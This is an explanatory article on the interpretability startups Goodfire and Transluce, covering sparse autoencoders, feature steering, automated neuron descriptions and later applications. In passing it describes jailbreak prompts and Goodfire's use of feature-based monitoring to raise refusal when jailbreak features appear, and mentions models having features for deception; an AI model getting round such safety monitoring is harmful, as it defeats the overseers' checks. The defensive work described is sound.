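# Goodfire and Transluce: Two Interpretability Startups, 2024–2026

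## 2024: why and how the two organisations were founded

Goodfire and Transluce both work in interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Goodfire is a San Francisco company that builds tools for inspecting and editing the internal workings of AI models. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds open-source tools for understanding what AI systems do and why. Goodfire announced itself publicly in August 2024 and Transluce in October. They drew on the same recent research but differed on who should pay for it.

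Modern AI models are trained by adjusting billions of numbers to improve their predictions, not by writing rules by hand. Developers can measure what a model does, but they cannot tell why it does it by reading those numbers. Interpretability research exists because of this problem.

### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, computing units that each output a single number, called an activation, for a given input. One way to study a network is to find what makes each neuron's activation rise. This works for some neurons, but many others respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, cites a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the authors' own small language model, one neuron responded to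 academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A possible explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, also from Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen. They trained a tiny network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. Each concept was just a number in synthetic data. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

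Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so the concepts interfere. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a concept at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm because two rare concepts seldom occur together. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger networks have room for far more concepts. However, Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

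If the hypothesis is right, the unit worth examining is a direction across many neurons, and researchers need a way to find such directions. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the method on which Goodfire built its first product. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that appears to stand for one concept. Write x for the list of activations in one layer and f for the list of feature strengths, which is usually much longer. Then:

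- Encoder: f = ReLU(Ex + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Df + c
- Training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are used at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) uses a penalty of this form in its baseline. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, Anthropic, 2024) also multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening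 the directions.

A small example shows how the penalty works. A layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero, λ is 0.1, and the encoder weights for the three features are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder computes −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The first two features at strengths 3 and 4 would reconstruct the activations equally well, but the loss would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so training favours the single feature.

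The penalty also has the side effect of pulling feature strengths towards zero. At a strength of 4.95 instead of 5, the loss falls slightly further, to 0.4975, even though the reconstruction is now a little wrong. Gao and colleagues removed this pull by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features on each input.

SAEs grew quickly. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied them to a single layer of 512 neurons and extracted between 512 and 131,072 features. By May 2024 Templeton and colleagues had extracted about 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to security flaws in code or to deception. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word). But the SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about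 65% of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

In June 2024 Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and cut the share of dead features to 7%. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions dropped to the level of one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The features were evidently missing much of what made GPT-4 strong.

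OpenAI had meanwhile tried to automate the labelling of ordinary neurons. Its 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Just over 1,000 descriptions, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The method did worse on larger models. Goodfire's first tools would build on SAE features, and Transluce's would build on AI-written descriptions of neurons.

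### Goodfire: the case for a company

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting software company that matched graduates with employers and had raised about $80 million. He left in 2023 because he was worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and that December he published his reasoning in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dan Balsam, RippleMatch's founding engineer, became Goodfire's chief technology officer. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, Balsam had built AI into RippleMatch's products and found the models hard to engineer with because he could not see inside them.

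The third founder, Tom McGrath, had been a senior research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, where he helped start the interpretability team. Contrary Research reports that he left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to work on next, aiming to make interpretability useful through a company. A document he had written matched much of what Ho and Balsam believed, and the three teamed up.

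Contrary Research dates Goodfire's founding to June 2024. The firmest date is 15 August 2024, when Deng (2024) announced the company's first funding round in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, joined by Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Bluebirds Capital and several individual investors. Deng, a founding member of the technical staff, described Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Nam Nguyen, Liv Gorton and Thariq Shihipar also seem to have been on the early staff, since they co-wrote a post that Goodfire published in December 2024.

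Menlo's share of the round linked Goodfire to Anthropic from the start. Menlo Ventures, in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), counts the seed investment among the first from its Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic. Anthropic says Menlo finances the $100 million fund, while Anthropic gives the startups access to its products and research, along with $25,000 each in credits for its models. Anthropic first put its own money into Goodfire in the next round, in April 2025.

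Ho's argument for a company was mostly about scale. A nonprofit can grow only as far as donations allow, he wrote, while venture capital can fund faster growth and attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. He expected businesses to spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance, as he thought banks and cybersecurity customers already did. A startup could begin with short-term problems that businesses would pay to fix, and later be well placed to work on long-term ones. He did not think companies were inherently better than nonprofits, and he conceded that any venture-backed firm is unlikely to succeed.

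The sharpest reply came from a commenter at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He wrote that a company may start selling a product only to subsidise its safety research, then move its best people to the product because it needs the product to survive. Or it may set out to test the most powerful models and find that its paying customers all use weaker ones. Each step is easy to justify at the time. Ho agreed that the business model, the culture and the choice of investors would matter a great deal. Another commenter pointed out that money for safety work was scarce, so the alternative to a company was often no funding at all.

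Goodfire's seed announcement closely fits Ho's plan. The company offered developers a way to debug and edit their models with less retraining and less trial and error in writing prompts, and it named reducing catastrophic risk as its wider aim. The commenter from Apollo had doubted that the product would serve that aim. Goodfire's public benefit charter does not settle the question, because it lets directors weigh the mission against profit but does not specify which research to fund.

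### Transluce: the case for independence

Transluce's founders were both academics. Jacob Steinhardt, its chief executive, is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and previously worked at OpenAI, according to SCAI's conference biography, *Jacob Steinhardt*. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early research agenda, and helped create MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that became a standard measure of language models. Sarah Schwettmann, the chief scientist, earned a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and stayed there as a researcher.

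Her earlier work is the most direct precursor to what Transluce would build. At MIT, she and Tamar Rott Shaham led the development of MAIA, an AI agent that runs experiments to investigate neurons. As Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains, MAIA takes a question about a neuron, proposes inputs, examines the resulting activations and uses them to design new experiments. MAIA could therefore look for more examples, while OpenAI's system had written descriptions from a fixed set.

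Transluce went public on 23 October 2024. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), one of the lab's reports from that day, shows that the first researchers were Dami Choi, Vincent Huang, Kevin Meng and Daniel Johnson, alongside the two founders. *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, a later appeal for donations, lists among the lab's advisers Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Percy Liang, who supervised Steinhardt's doctorate at Stanford.

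Transluce is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a tax-exempt US charity, registered as Clarity AI Research Inc. Its early funding is much less well documented than Goodfire's. On its undated page *Our Purpose*, Transluce thanks Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, among other philanthropic supporters, but gives no amounts, so it is not certain that these two funded the launch.

In the letter that launched the lab, Transluce's founders argued that even experts cannot reliably predict how an AI system will behave once people are using it, yet adoption is very fast. Deciding whether a model is safe to release is therefore a public concern, and they argued that the companies that build the models should not be the main judges because they have a commercial interest in the answer. Outsiders need their own tools, and the founders wanted these to be open because outsiders will trust them only if anyone can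 inspect, test and criticise them.

Transluce argued that its methods had to scale because human researchers working by hand could not keep up. A model's activations fill megabytes with unlabelled numbers, its possible behaviours multiply with every possible prompt, and its training data are as large as the internet. Transluce proposed to train AI agents to search all this data and explain the results to people. The amount of data would then become an advantage, since the agents could learn from it. The lab planned to start with models whose weights (the learned numbers) anyone can download, let the public vet its methods on those models, and only then take the methods to the leading AI companies and to governments.

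Readers of the letter on LessWrong raised two objections. One asked how the tools would work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, whose weights are secret. An outsider can test such a model's behaviour by prompting it, but cannot read its activations without the owner's help, so for the most important models half of the programme depended on the companies it was meant to check. Another reader warned that developers would train their models towards any test they could download, until a good score no longer meant much. An evaluator that keeps its test private and runs it as a service can at least count how many times developers try it. This objection is serious for a lab committed to openness, although it applies more to scored tests than to tools for exploring a model.

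Ho had written about how to fund safety work, while Steinhardt and Schwettmann had written about who should judge it. Their positions conflict less than they seem to. A developer that buys a debugging tool is fixing its own product, and nobody has to rely on its claims. The conflict of interest becomes serious when the developer, or a supplier that depends on its fees, tells the public that the product is safe. Goodfire was not offering such assurances in 2024.

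### Were they first?

Deng called Goodfire's product the first to apply interpretability research to the practical understanding and editing of AI models. The claim would be wrong if it were about research, because Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all had interpretability teams before Goodfire existed, and Templeton and colleagues had already changed Claude's behaviour by adjusting its features.

Conjecture, a London AI safety company outside the large labs, took up the subject before Goodfire. It published *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in late 2022, almost a year before Anthropic's first SAE paper. Its researchers Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun built artificial activations from known features and showed that a simple SAE could recover them. *Replication*, a follow-up by other researchers, reported that the method still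 struggled on real models. Those researchers had to write their own code because Conjecture's was proprietary. Sharkey went on to co-found Apollo Research, which did interpretability research as well as testing, and later joined Goodfire.

Jessica Rumbelow launched Leap Labs as an interpretability startup in 2023. Guide Labs raised a $9.3 million seed round, larger than Goodfire's, to build models that are interpretable by design rather than interpret existing models. Contrary Research lists two more interpretability companies from 2024, Tilde and Reticular. Tilde released a system for controlling models through SAE features a week before Goodfire launched its main product, Ember, in December.

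Only a narrow version of the claim remains. According to Contrary Research, Ember was the first hosted service that let developers read or change a large language model's features over the internet, without training an SAE or running the model themselves. Goodfire was early in selling that convenience, but others had developed the underlying method. Transluce's founders made no comparable claim in their letter. Their lab stood out for combining nonprofit status, open-source tools and the use of AI agents as investigators. Schwettmann had already tried using agents this way at MIT.

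## September 2024 to January 2025: the first tools, built on features and on neurons

Goodfire released a demonstration in September 2024, its main product Ember in December, and the SAEs behind Ember in January 2025. Transluce released its first tools in October 2024. Both groups worked on Llama, Meta's family of models, whose weights anyone can download. Both wanted users to be able to trace a behaviour to something inside the model and change it. Goodfire let users adjust SAE features, while Transluce let them adjust individual neurons.

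### Goodfire's preview: finding a feature and changing it

The preview, launched on 25 September 2024, was a chat window for Llama 3 8B, a small model with about eight billion weights. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes training an SAE on activations from layer 19 as the model processed LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. SAEs trained on ordinary web text gave interesting features, but these worked less well in a chat. Goodfire suspected that many features that set a reply's style are active on the markers between conversation turns, which web pages do not contain.

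An SAE's features come without labels, so Goodfire showed Claude pieces of text that activated each feature, weakly as well as strongly, and asked what they had in common. Goodfire then tested each label by checking whether a language model could use it to identify text that activated the feature. The labels were least reliable for many of the most influential features, which tend to be active on punctuation or at turning points in a reply. Claude described the punctuation and missed the information the feature carried about the earlier text.

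The preview also showed users which features mattered for a particular reply. Before choosing its next token, a language model gives every possible token a score. For each feature, Goodfire calculated how much slightly increasing it would raise the chosen token's score relative to the average score of all tokens. Subtracting the average removes the effect of features that raise every score equally. Goodfire added up the results over all positions in the conversation and listed the features with the highest totals.

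The user could then set a feature anywhere between the highest value Goodfire had recorded for it and the negative of that value. An SAE never produces negative strengths itself, but setting one blocks the feature. In the notation of the SAE formula given earlier, where f is the list of feature strengths and the columns of D are the feature directions, the edit is:

x_new = x + D(f_new − f)

Suppose the two neurons in the earlier SAE example have activations (2.6, 4.3). The encoder gives strengths of 0, 0 and 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the SAE has missed (−0.4, 0.3). If a user doubles the third feature to 10, the activations become (2.6, 4.3) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 8.3). Steering doesn't change the part the SAE missed, and the rest of the network continues from the new activations.

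Editing some features reliably changed the model's behaviour, while editing others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Goodfire guessed that the model represents some concepts across several layers, so an edit at layer 19 changes only part of them. It also found groups of near-duplicate features. Strengthening one feature in a group was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour often required suppressing several.

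### Ember and the pirate test

Ember, launched on 23 December 2024, gave developers the same kind of control in their own programs. It supported Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart* guide, developers could find features by searching the labels by meaning, comparing two sets of example texts to see which features told them apart, or describing the desired behaviour and letting a function called Auto Steer choose the features and their strengths. Edits could also be conditional. One example raises two joke features to 0.5 whenever the model is talking about pirates, and another stops the reply if the pirate features rise above 0.75.

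Goodfire was most interested in using conditional edits against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When features typical of a jailbreak appeared, Ember would turn up the feature for refusing. Early users included Apollo Research, the AI testing firm Haize Labs and the Japanese internet company Rakuten.

The most informative test of steering from this period is in Goodfire's own *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a single feature for talking like a pirate. Claude graded each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

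| Strength | What happened to the answer |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| 0.5 | The style shifts fully and the grade jumps |
| 0.6 | Most facts are right, but the size of the galaxy is wrong |
| 1.0 | Many facts are wrong, and some quantities are in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim is wrong, but the grade is still high |

Steering was useful only in a narrow range, because factual errors appeared soon after the style changed. Goodfire did not know how steering damaged the model's recall of facts. The grades did not reflect these errors because Claude had not been asked to check facts. Goodfire thought that asking Claude to check facts would probably fix this, but that graders might miss other problems, so people still needed to read the answers.

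The same blind spot may affect the evidence for the SAEs that Goodfire released on 10 January 2025. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored steered replies from 0 to 10 for coherence of behaviour and relevance to the task. A false answer could score well on both if it was fluent and relevant. The SAEs take activations from layer 19 of the 8B model and layer 50 of the 70B model, and have on average 91 and 121 active features respectively.

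Features can also serve as inputs to a classifier. In Goodfire's example, a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no tests) classified the sentiment of financial text using just three features of Llama 3.1 8B, which Goodfire had labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". An advantage of this classifier is that a person can read the whole rule. It was right 75% of the time, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess the most common label.

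Goodfire found that SAEs worked better for steering when they had fewer features in total, had fewer active at once, and were trained on a layer near the middle of the model. It expected classification to work better with a larger set of features from an early or late layer, depending on the task. Because the best set of features depends on how it will be used, an SAE is not a neutral list of a model's concepts.

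Goodfire also removed about 30% of the features in its Llama 3.1 8B SAE and 3.5% of those in the 70B one, but both figures include dead features, so the share removed for being harmful was smaller. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which the SAEs had learned from the chat data. McGrath writes in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that Ember also filtered what users typed and what the model returned. The public SAEs also lacked some features. Goodfire offers these to safety researchers on request, according to *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, the notes that accompany the 70B download.

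Removing a feature from an SAE takes away a convenient control but leaves Llama itself unchanged, and anyone with enough computing power could train another SAE on the same public model. It also makes the tool less useful for checking a model for dangerous behaviour, which is presumably why Goodfire made the exception for researchers.

### How Auto Steer compared with a plain instruction

The obvious alternative to steering a model is prompting it. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* presented steering as an addition to prompting, for cases where rewording the prompt no longer helps. Auto Steer was the easiest part of Ember to test against a prompt because, like a prompt, it needs only a short description of the behaviour. It generates examples that do and do not show the behaviour, finds the features that separate them, and calculates a steering strength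 for each feature.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tried it on 171 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, three from each of its 57 subjects. They asked for 14 styles, such as humorous, concise or misleading. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded how well each answer showed the style and how coherent it was, and the researchers checked whether the final choice was correct.

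| Model | Method | Style (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer changed the style more than the prompt did, but it made the answers much worse. When it steered the 8B model towards being educational and accessible, accuracy fell to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Goodfire recommended using Auto Steer together with a prompt, but this did not solve the problem. Accuracy was 52.9% on the 8B model and 79.0% on the larger one.

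The comparison somewhat favors prompting. On the 70B model, the prompt preserved accuracy but moved the average style score by only 0.02. A fairer test would weaken the steering until both methods changed the style equally, and the pirate test suggests that a lower strength would preserve many of the facts. Sprejer and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer marker, so some of the lost accuracy came from replies that never gave a usable answer.

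Sprejer's earlier post *Mind the Coherence Gap* (2025) describes a smaller test, run in January 2025 with 10 styles and 30 open-ended prompts for each. Prompting matched or beat Auto Steer on style without any loss of coherence. On the 70B model, Sprejer also had Llama pick three features from the top ten in Ember's search and set their strengths, and this beat Auto Steer on both measures. Part of the problem therefore seems to be how Auto Steer chose its features and strengths. Even so, neither test gave developers much reason to pay for steering when they could add a sentence to the prompt for free.

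### What became of Ember

In December 2024 Ember was the name of a service for two versions of Llama, but in April 2025 Goodfire's *Announcing Our 50M Series A* described Ember as a universal platform that would work with any model. By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated both the SAE demonstration and the service that developers called from their programs, but the public SAEs remained available. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can browse and test features, announced support for the 70B SAE in its *Fall Update*.

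Goodfire's next platform was Silico. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire offers it to companies that train or fine-tune their own models, whereas the earlier product let any developer adjust a ready-made list of features. The central part of Silico is an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. In its 2024 preview, Goodfire had already suggested building agents that would form and test hypotheses about features. Silico began as an internal tool, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Balsam, and costs enterprise customers $1,000 a month per user.

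### Transluce: describing every neuron in a model

Transluce launched with three demonstrations: a database of neuron descriptions, an interface called Monitor that uses them, and a set of AI agents that search for prompts that bring out a given behaviour. The database covers all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each neuron has one description for its strongly positive activations and another for its strongly negative ones, because different inputs can cause each.

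Choi and colleagues started from OpenAI's method of labelling neurons with GPT-4 and made it both cheaper and more accurate. Their version has four steps:

1. **Collect examples.** Run the model on a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web text, and keep the passages on which the neuron's activation is most extreme.
2. **Write many descriptions.** Show a language model 10 to 20 of these passages with the most active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common. Repeat with different passages to get a varied set of answers.
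3. **Score each description.** Give the description to a second model, the simulator, along with 25 new passages: 20 on which the neuron is highly active and 5 chosen at random. The simulator predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.
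4. **Train a better describer.** Take the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and train the describing model to produce descriptions like these at the first attempt.

Scoring matters because most descriptions are poor. For one neuron in the model's last layer, five descriptions scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best was that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and one of the worst was that it responds to technical information. The five random passages help catch vague descriptions like that one, because a simulator using one will predict activity where there is none.

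A describer without the training in step 4 would need about 150 attempts to match the best of 50 from the trained one. For the final database, Choi and colleagues generated 25 descriptions for each direction of each neuron and kept the best. Writing the descriptions cost about $16,000 and scoring them cost $5,000, or $0.046 per neuron in total. A human expert took six hours to describe 100 neurons in one direction each, and at that rate would need almost 14 years of full-time work to do the same for every neuron in the model.

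The automated descriptions of those 100 neurons scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for the expert's. The expert was one of the researchers and had scored best among four people who tried the task. But Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on descriptions from a similar AI describer, so it may have been better at using machine-written descriptions than human ones. They repeated the scoring with a larger Llama model that had no such training, and the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automated method also had the advantage of 25 attempts per neuron, against about three for the expert.

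This supports the claim that the method can replace a person at this task, but the descriptions are still incomplete. They cover only the passages on which a neuron is most active, and Choi and colleagues noticed that a neuron can influence a reply at much lower activity, where its description may not hold. The descriptions also do not explain how the model uses a neuron's output.

### Monitor and the question of 9.11 and 9.8

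Monitor is the interface for using these descriptions. A user chats with Llama 3.1 8B, and Monitor finds the neurons involved in a reply and groups those with related descriptions. The user can then strengthen or silence a group by describing it in ordinary words.

Transluce's main example was a well-known mistake in which many language models said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. When Llama made this mistake in Monitor, one of the groups consisted of neurons whose descriptions mentioned Bible verses. This suggested that the model may have been treating the numbers as verses, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

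Transluce then tested the idea on 1,280 questions. Llama answered 55% correctly, hardly better than guessing between two numbers. When Transluce silenced 500 of the Bible-verse neurons, about one in 900 of those in the database, Llama answered 76% correctly. Silencing random neurons had little effect, so the improvement did not come from merely disturbing the network. The increase is also far too large to be sampling noise with this many questions.

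The experiment shows that these neurons contribute to the mistake, but it is less certain that they do so by making the model treat decimals as Bible verses. Choi and colleagues had seen "bible" neurons activate on text unrelated to the Bible, and they suggested superposition as a possible cause. If so, the same neurons also represent some other concept, and silencing them may help for a reason their descriptions do not cover. The control with random neurons cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Transluce also warned of overfitting, in which case the intervention would work better on those particular questions than on new ones.

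A user commenting on Transluce's founding letter described using Monitor in the same way. When the user asked Llama how many times the letter r appears in "berry", it answered zero. Monitor showed a group of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user silenced them, Llama gave the correct answer, two. The user had already spent some time trying to fix letter-counting errors with SAEs. This is a single anecdote, but Monitor gave someone outside the lab a plausible cause for an error and a quick way to test it, as Transluce had intended. Transluce later published code for describing and steering neurons as *observatory* on its GitHub page, *Open & Scalable Technology for Understanding AI Systems*.

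### Why Goodfire began with features and Transluce with neurons

Goodfire used SAEs because of the superposition hypothesis, which implies that several concepts can share one neuron. Such a neuron is a poor control because changing it affects all of those concepts. Goodfire admitted that the hypothesis was still largely an intuition with little direct evidence outside toy models, although the success of SAEs gave it some support. Features also suited a product because a developer who wants a more concise chatbot can understand a control labelled "conciseness", and may be able to get the effect by changing one number.

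Transluce accepted that neurons can mix concepts but used neurons anyway. Choi and colleagues found that good descriptions made neurons useful for understanding a model, without the computation needed to train an SAE. They also thought the mixing might be informative. If a model makes a mistake because two concepts share a neuron, an investigator has to look at that neuron to find out. Neurons are also the model's own units, so an investigator who uses them does not risk missing an error caused by activity that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

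The drawback of using neurons is that a single concept may involve hundreds of them, as it did in the Bible-verse experiment. Transluce could manage this because AI described and grouped the neurons, and users could work with whole groups at a time. The four steps of its method can also describe SAE features, and Choi and colleagues left open which unit would work better for which task.

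## 2025–2026: Goodfire's investors, its uses in science and industry, and its changes of method

On 17 April 2025 Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A, the first large investment round after seed funding, led by Menlo Ventures. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, the other investors included Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing and South Park Commons. Goodfire planned to spend the money on research and on developing Ember with customers. It also wanted to collaborate with the companies that build the most advanced models, and to demonstrate its work on image, reasoning and scientific models.

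Several established researchers joined Goodfire, including Lee Sharkey, formerly of Conjecture, and Nick Cammarata, who, according to the unofficial reference site Longterm Wiki, had started OpenAI's interpretability team. Cammarata was writing for Goodfire by May 2025. In June, Goodfire published work by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into understandable parts.

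Goodfire's Series B followed on 5 February 2026. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* gives the amount raised as $150 million and the company's valuation as $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Menlo, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Goodfire did not name Anthropic this time, although its list ends with "and others". The three rounds total $207 million. Ember closed around then, and Goodfire now described the two main uses of interpretability as learning new science from models and controlling what models learn in training.

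### Evolution inside a DNA model

The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, built Evo 2 with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities. Evo 2 works like a language model but learned from more than nine trillion letters of DNA and RNA instead of text. Goodfire collaborated on the model from the start, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), which marked the model's publication in the journal *Nature*, lists it as a collaborator.

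Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, from February 2025, describes SAEs trained on layer 26 of the model. Some features matched known biology, such as the α-helix, a coiled shape found in many proteins. Work on steering these features to guide the DNA that Evo 2 generates was still at an early stage.

In August 2025 Goodfire asked whether Evo 2 had learned how closely species are related. Biologists already have a reference tree for bacteria, so Goodfire could check the answer. It ran 4,000-letter stretches of DNA from more than 2,400 bacterial species through the model, covering about 5% of each genome. It averaged the layer 24 activations over the second half of each stretch, where the model had enough context, and then over all of a species' stretches to get a single point for that species.

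Goodfire then compared distances between points with distances on the tree. Straight-line distance can mislead if the points lie on a curved surface, just as a tunnel through the Earth is shorter than any route over its surface. Goodfire therefore linked each species to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path along the links. These path lengths had a correlation of 0.78 with evolutionary distance. Goodfire also trained a projection into a few dimensions in which the angle between two species predicts their evolutionary distance. The correlation was 0.98 on branches of the tree held out of training.

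An outside attempt got much weaker results. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes four and a half days of work by Jake Yukich and a collaborator in October 2025, using 2,458 species. Their correlations were 0.379 for the paths and 0.504 for the projection. They scored the projection on the same species they had trained it on, which normally inflates a result, so the gap from 0.98 is wider than it looks. They blamed their choice of species, which came from three chunks of Evo 2's training data, but could not check this because Goodfire had not specified which species it used. The pattern seems real, but its strength is uncertain.

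It is also unclear what the pattern consists of. For example, related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the letters G and C in their DNA. A model that tracked such statistics would place relatives close together without representing ancestry itself.

CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026) tested Goodfire's SAE on 1,500 DNA snippets from three plants and two mammals. Scores ran from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting. The features separated every plant from every animal perfectly, and human from mouse at 0.774. They scored only 0.545 in humans and 0.500 in mice at telling the start of a gene from the gene itself. On whether a regulator switches a gene on or off, they scored 0.506, though with only 50 genes of each kind. The CAIRN Institute is little known, but its results suggest that recognising lineages is far easier than learning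 how genes work.

In January 2026, Goodfire reported that it had found a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's by examining a model from the company Prima Mente. The model was built from epigenetic data, which record chemical marks on DNA. Goodfire called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. A biomarker found this way must still hold up in new patients before doctors can use it.

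### Personal data in Rakuten's messages

Rakuten, an early Ember user, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and emails from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. For privacy reasons, it could not train a detector on real customer data, so it had to use artificial messages to train one that would work on real messages in both English and Japanese.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, from October 2025, sets out the solution. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the main model and reads each message. An SAE turns the activations at layer 12 into strengths for 32,768 features, and a probe, a small classifier, uses these to label each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or none. Goodfire compared this SAE probe with several alternatives. Its main measure was recall, the share of real personal data that a method finds.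 It also used the F1 score, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector that finds 90% of the personal data but is right in only half its alarms has an F1 of 0.64.

| Alternative | What it reads | Result compared with the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Llama's raw activations | Lower recall on real messages |
| Attention probe | Raw activations or SAE features, from several tokens together | Lower recall on real messages, but closer |
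| DeBERTa, a smaller model trained for the task | The text | Equal on exact matches, better on partial ones |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | The text | F1 of 51%, against 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini, prompted | The text | Similar accuracy at 10 times the cost |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | The text | Similar accuracy at 500 times the cost |

Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. Goodfire calls this the first known case of a business using SAEs to filter a language model's inputs or outputs.

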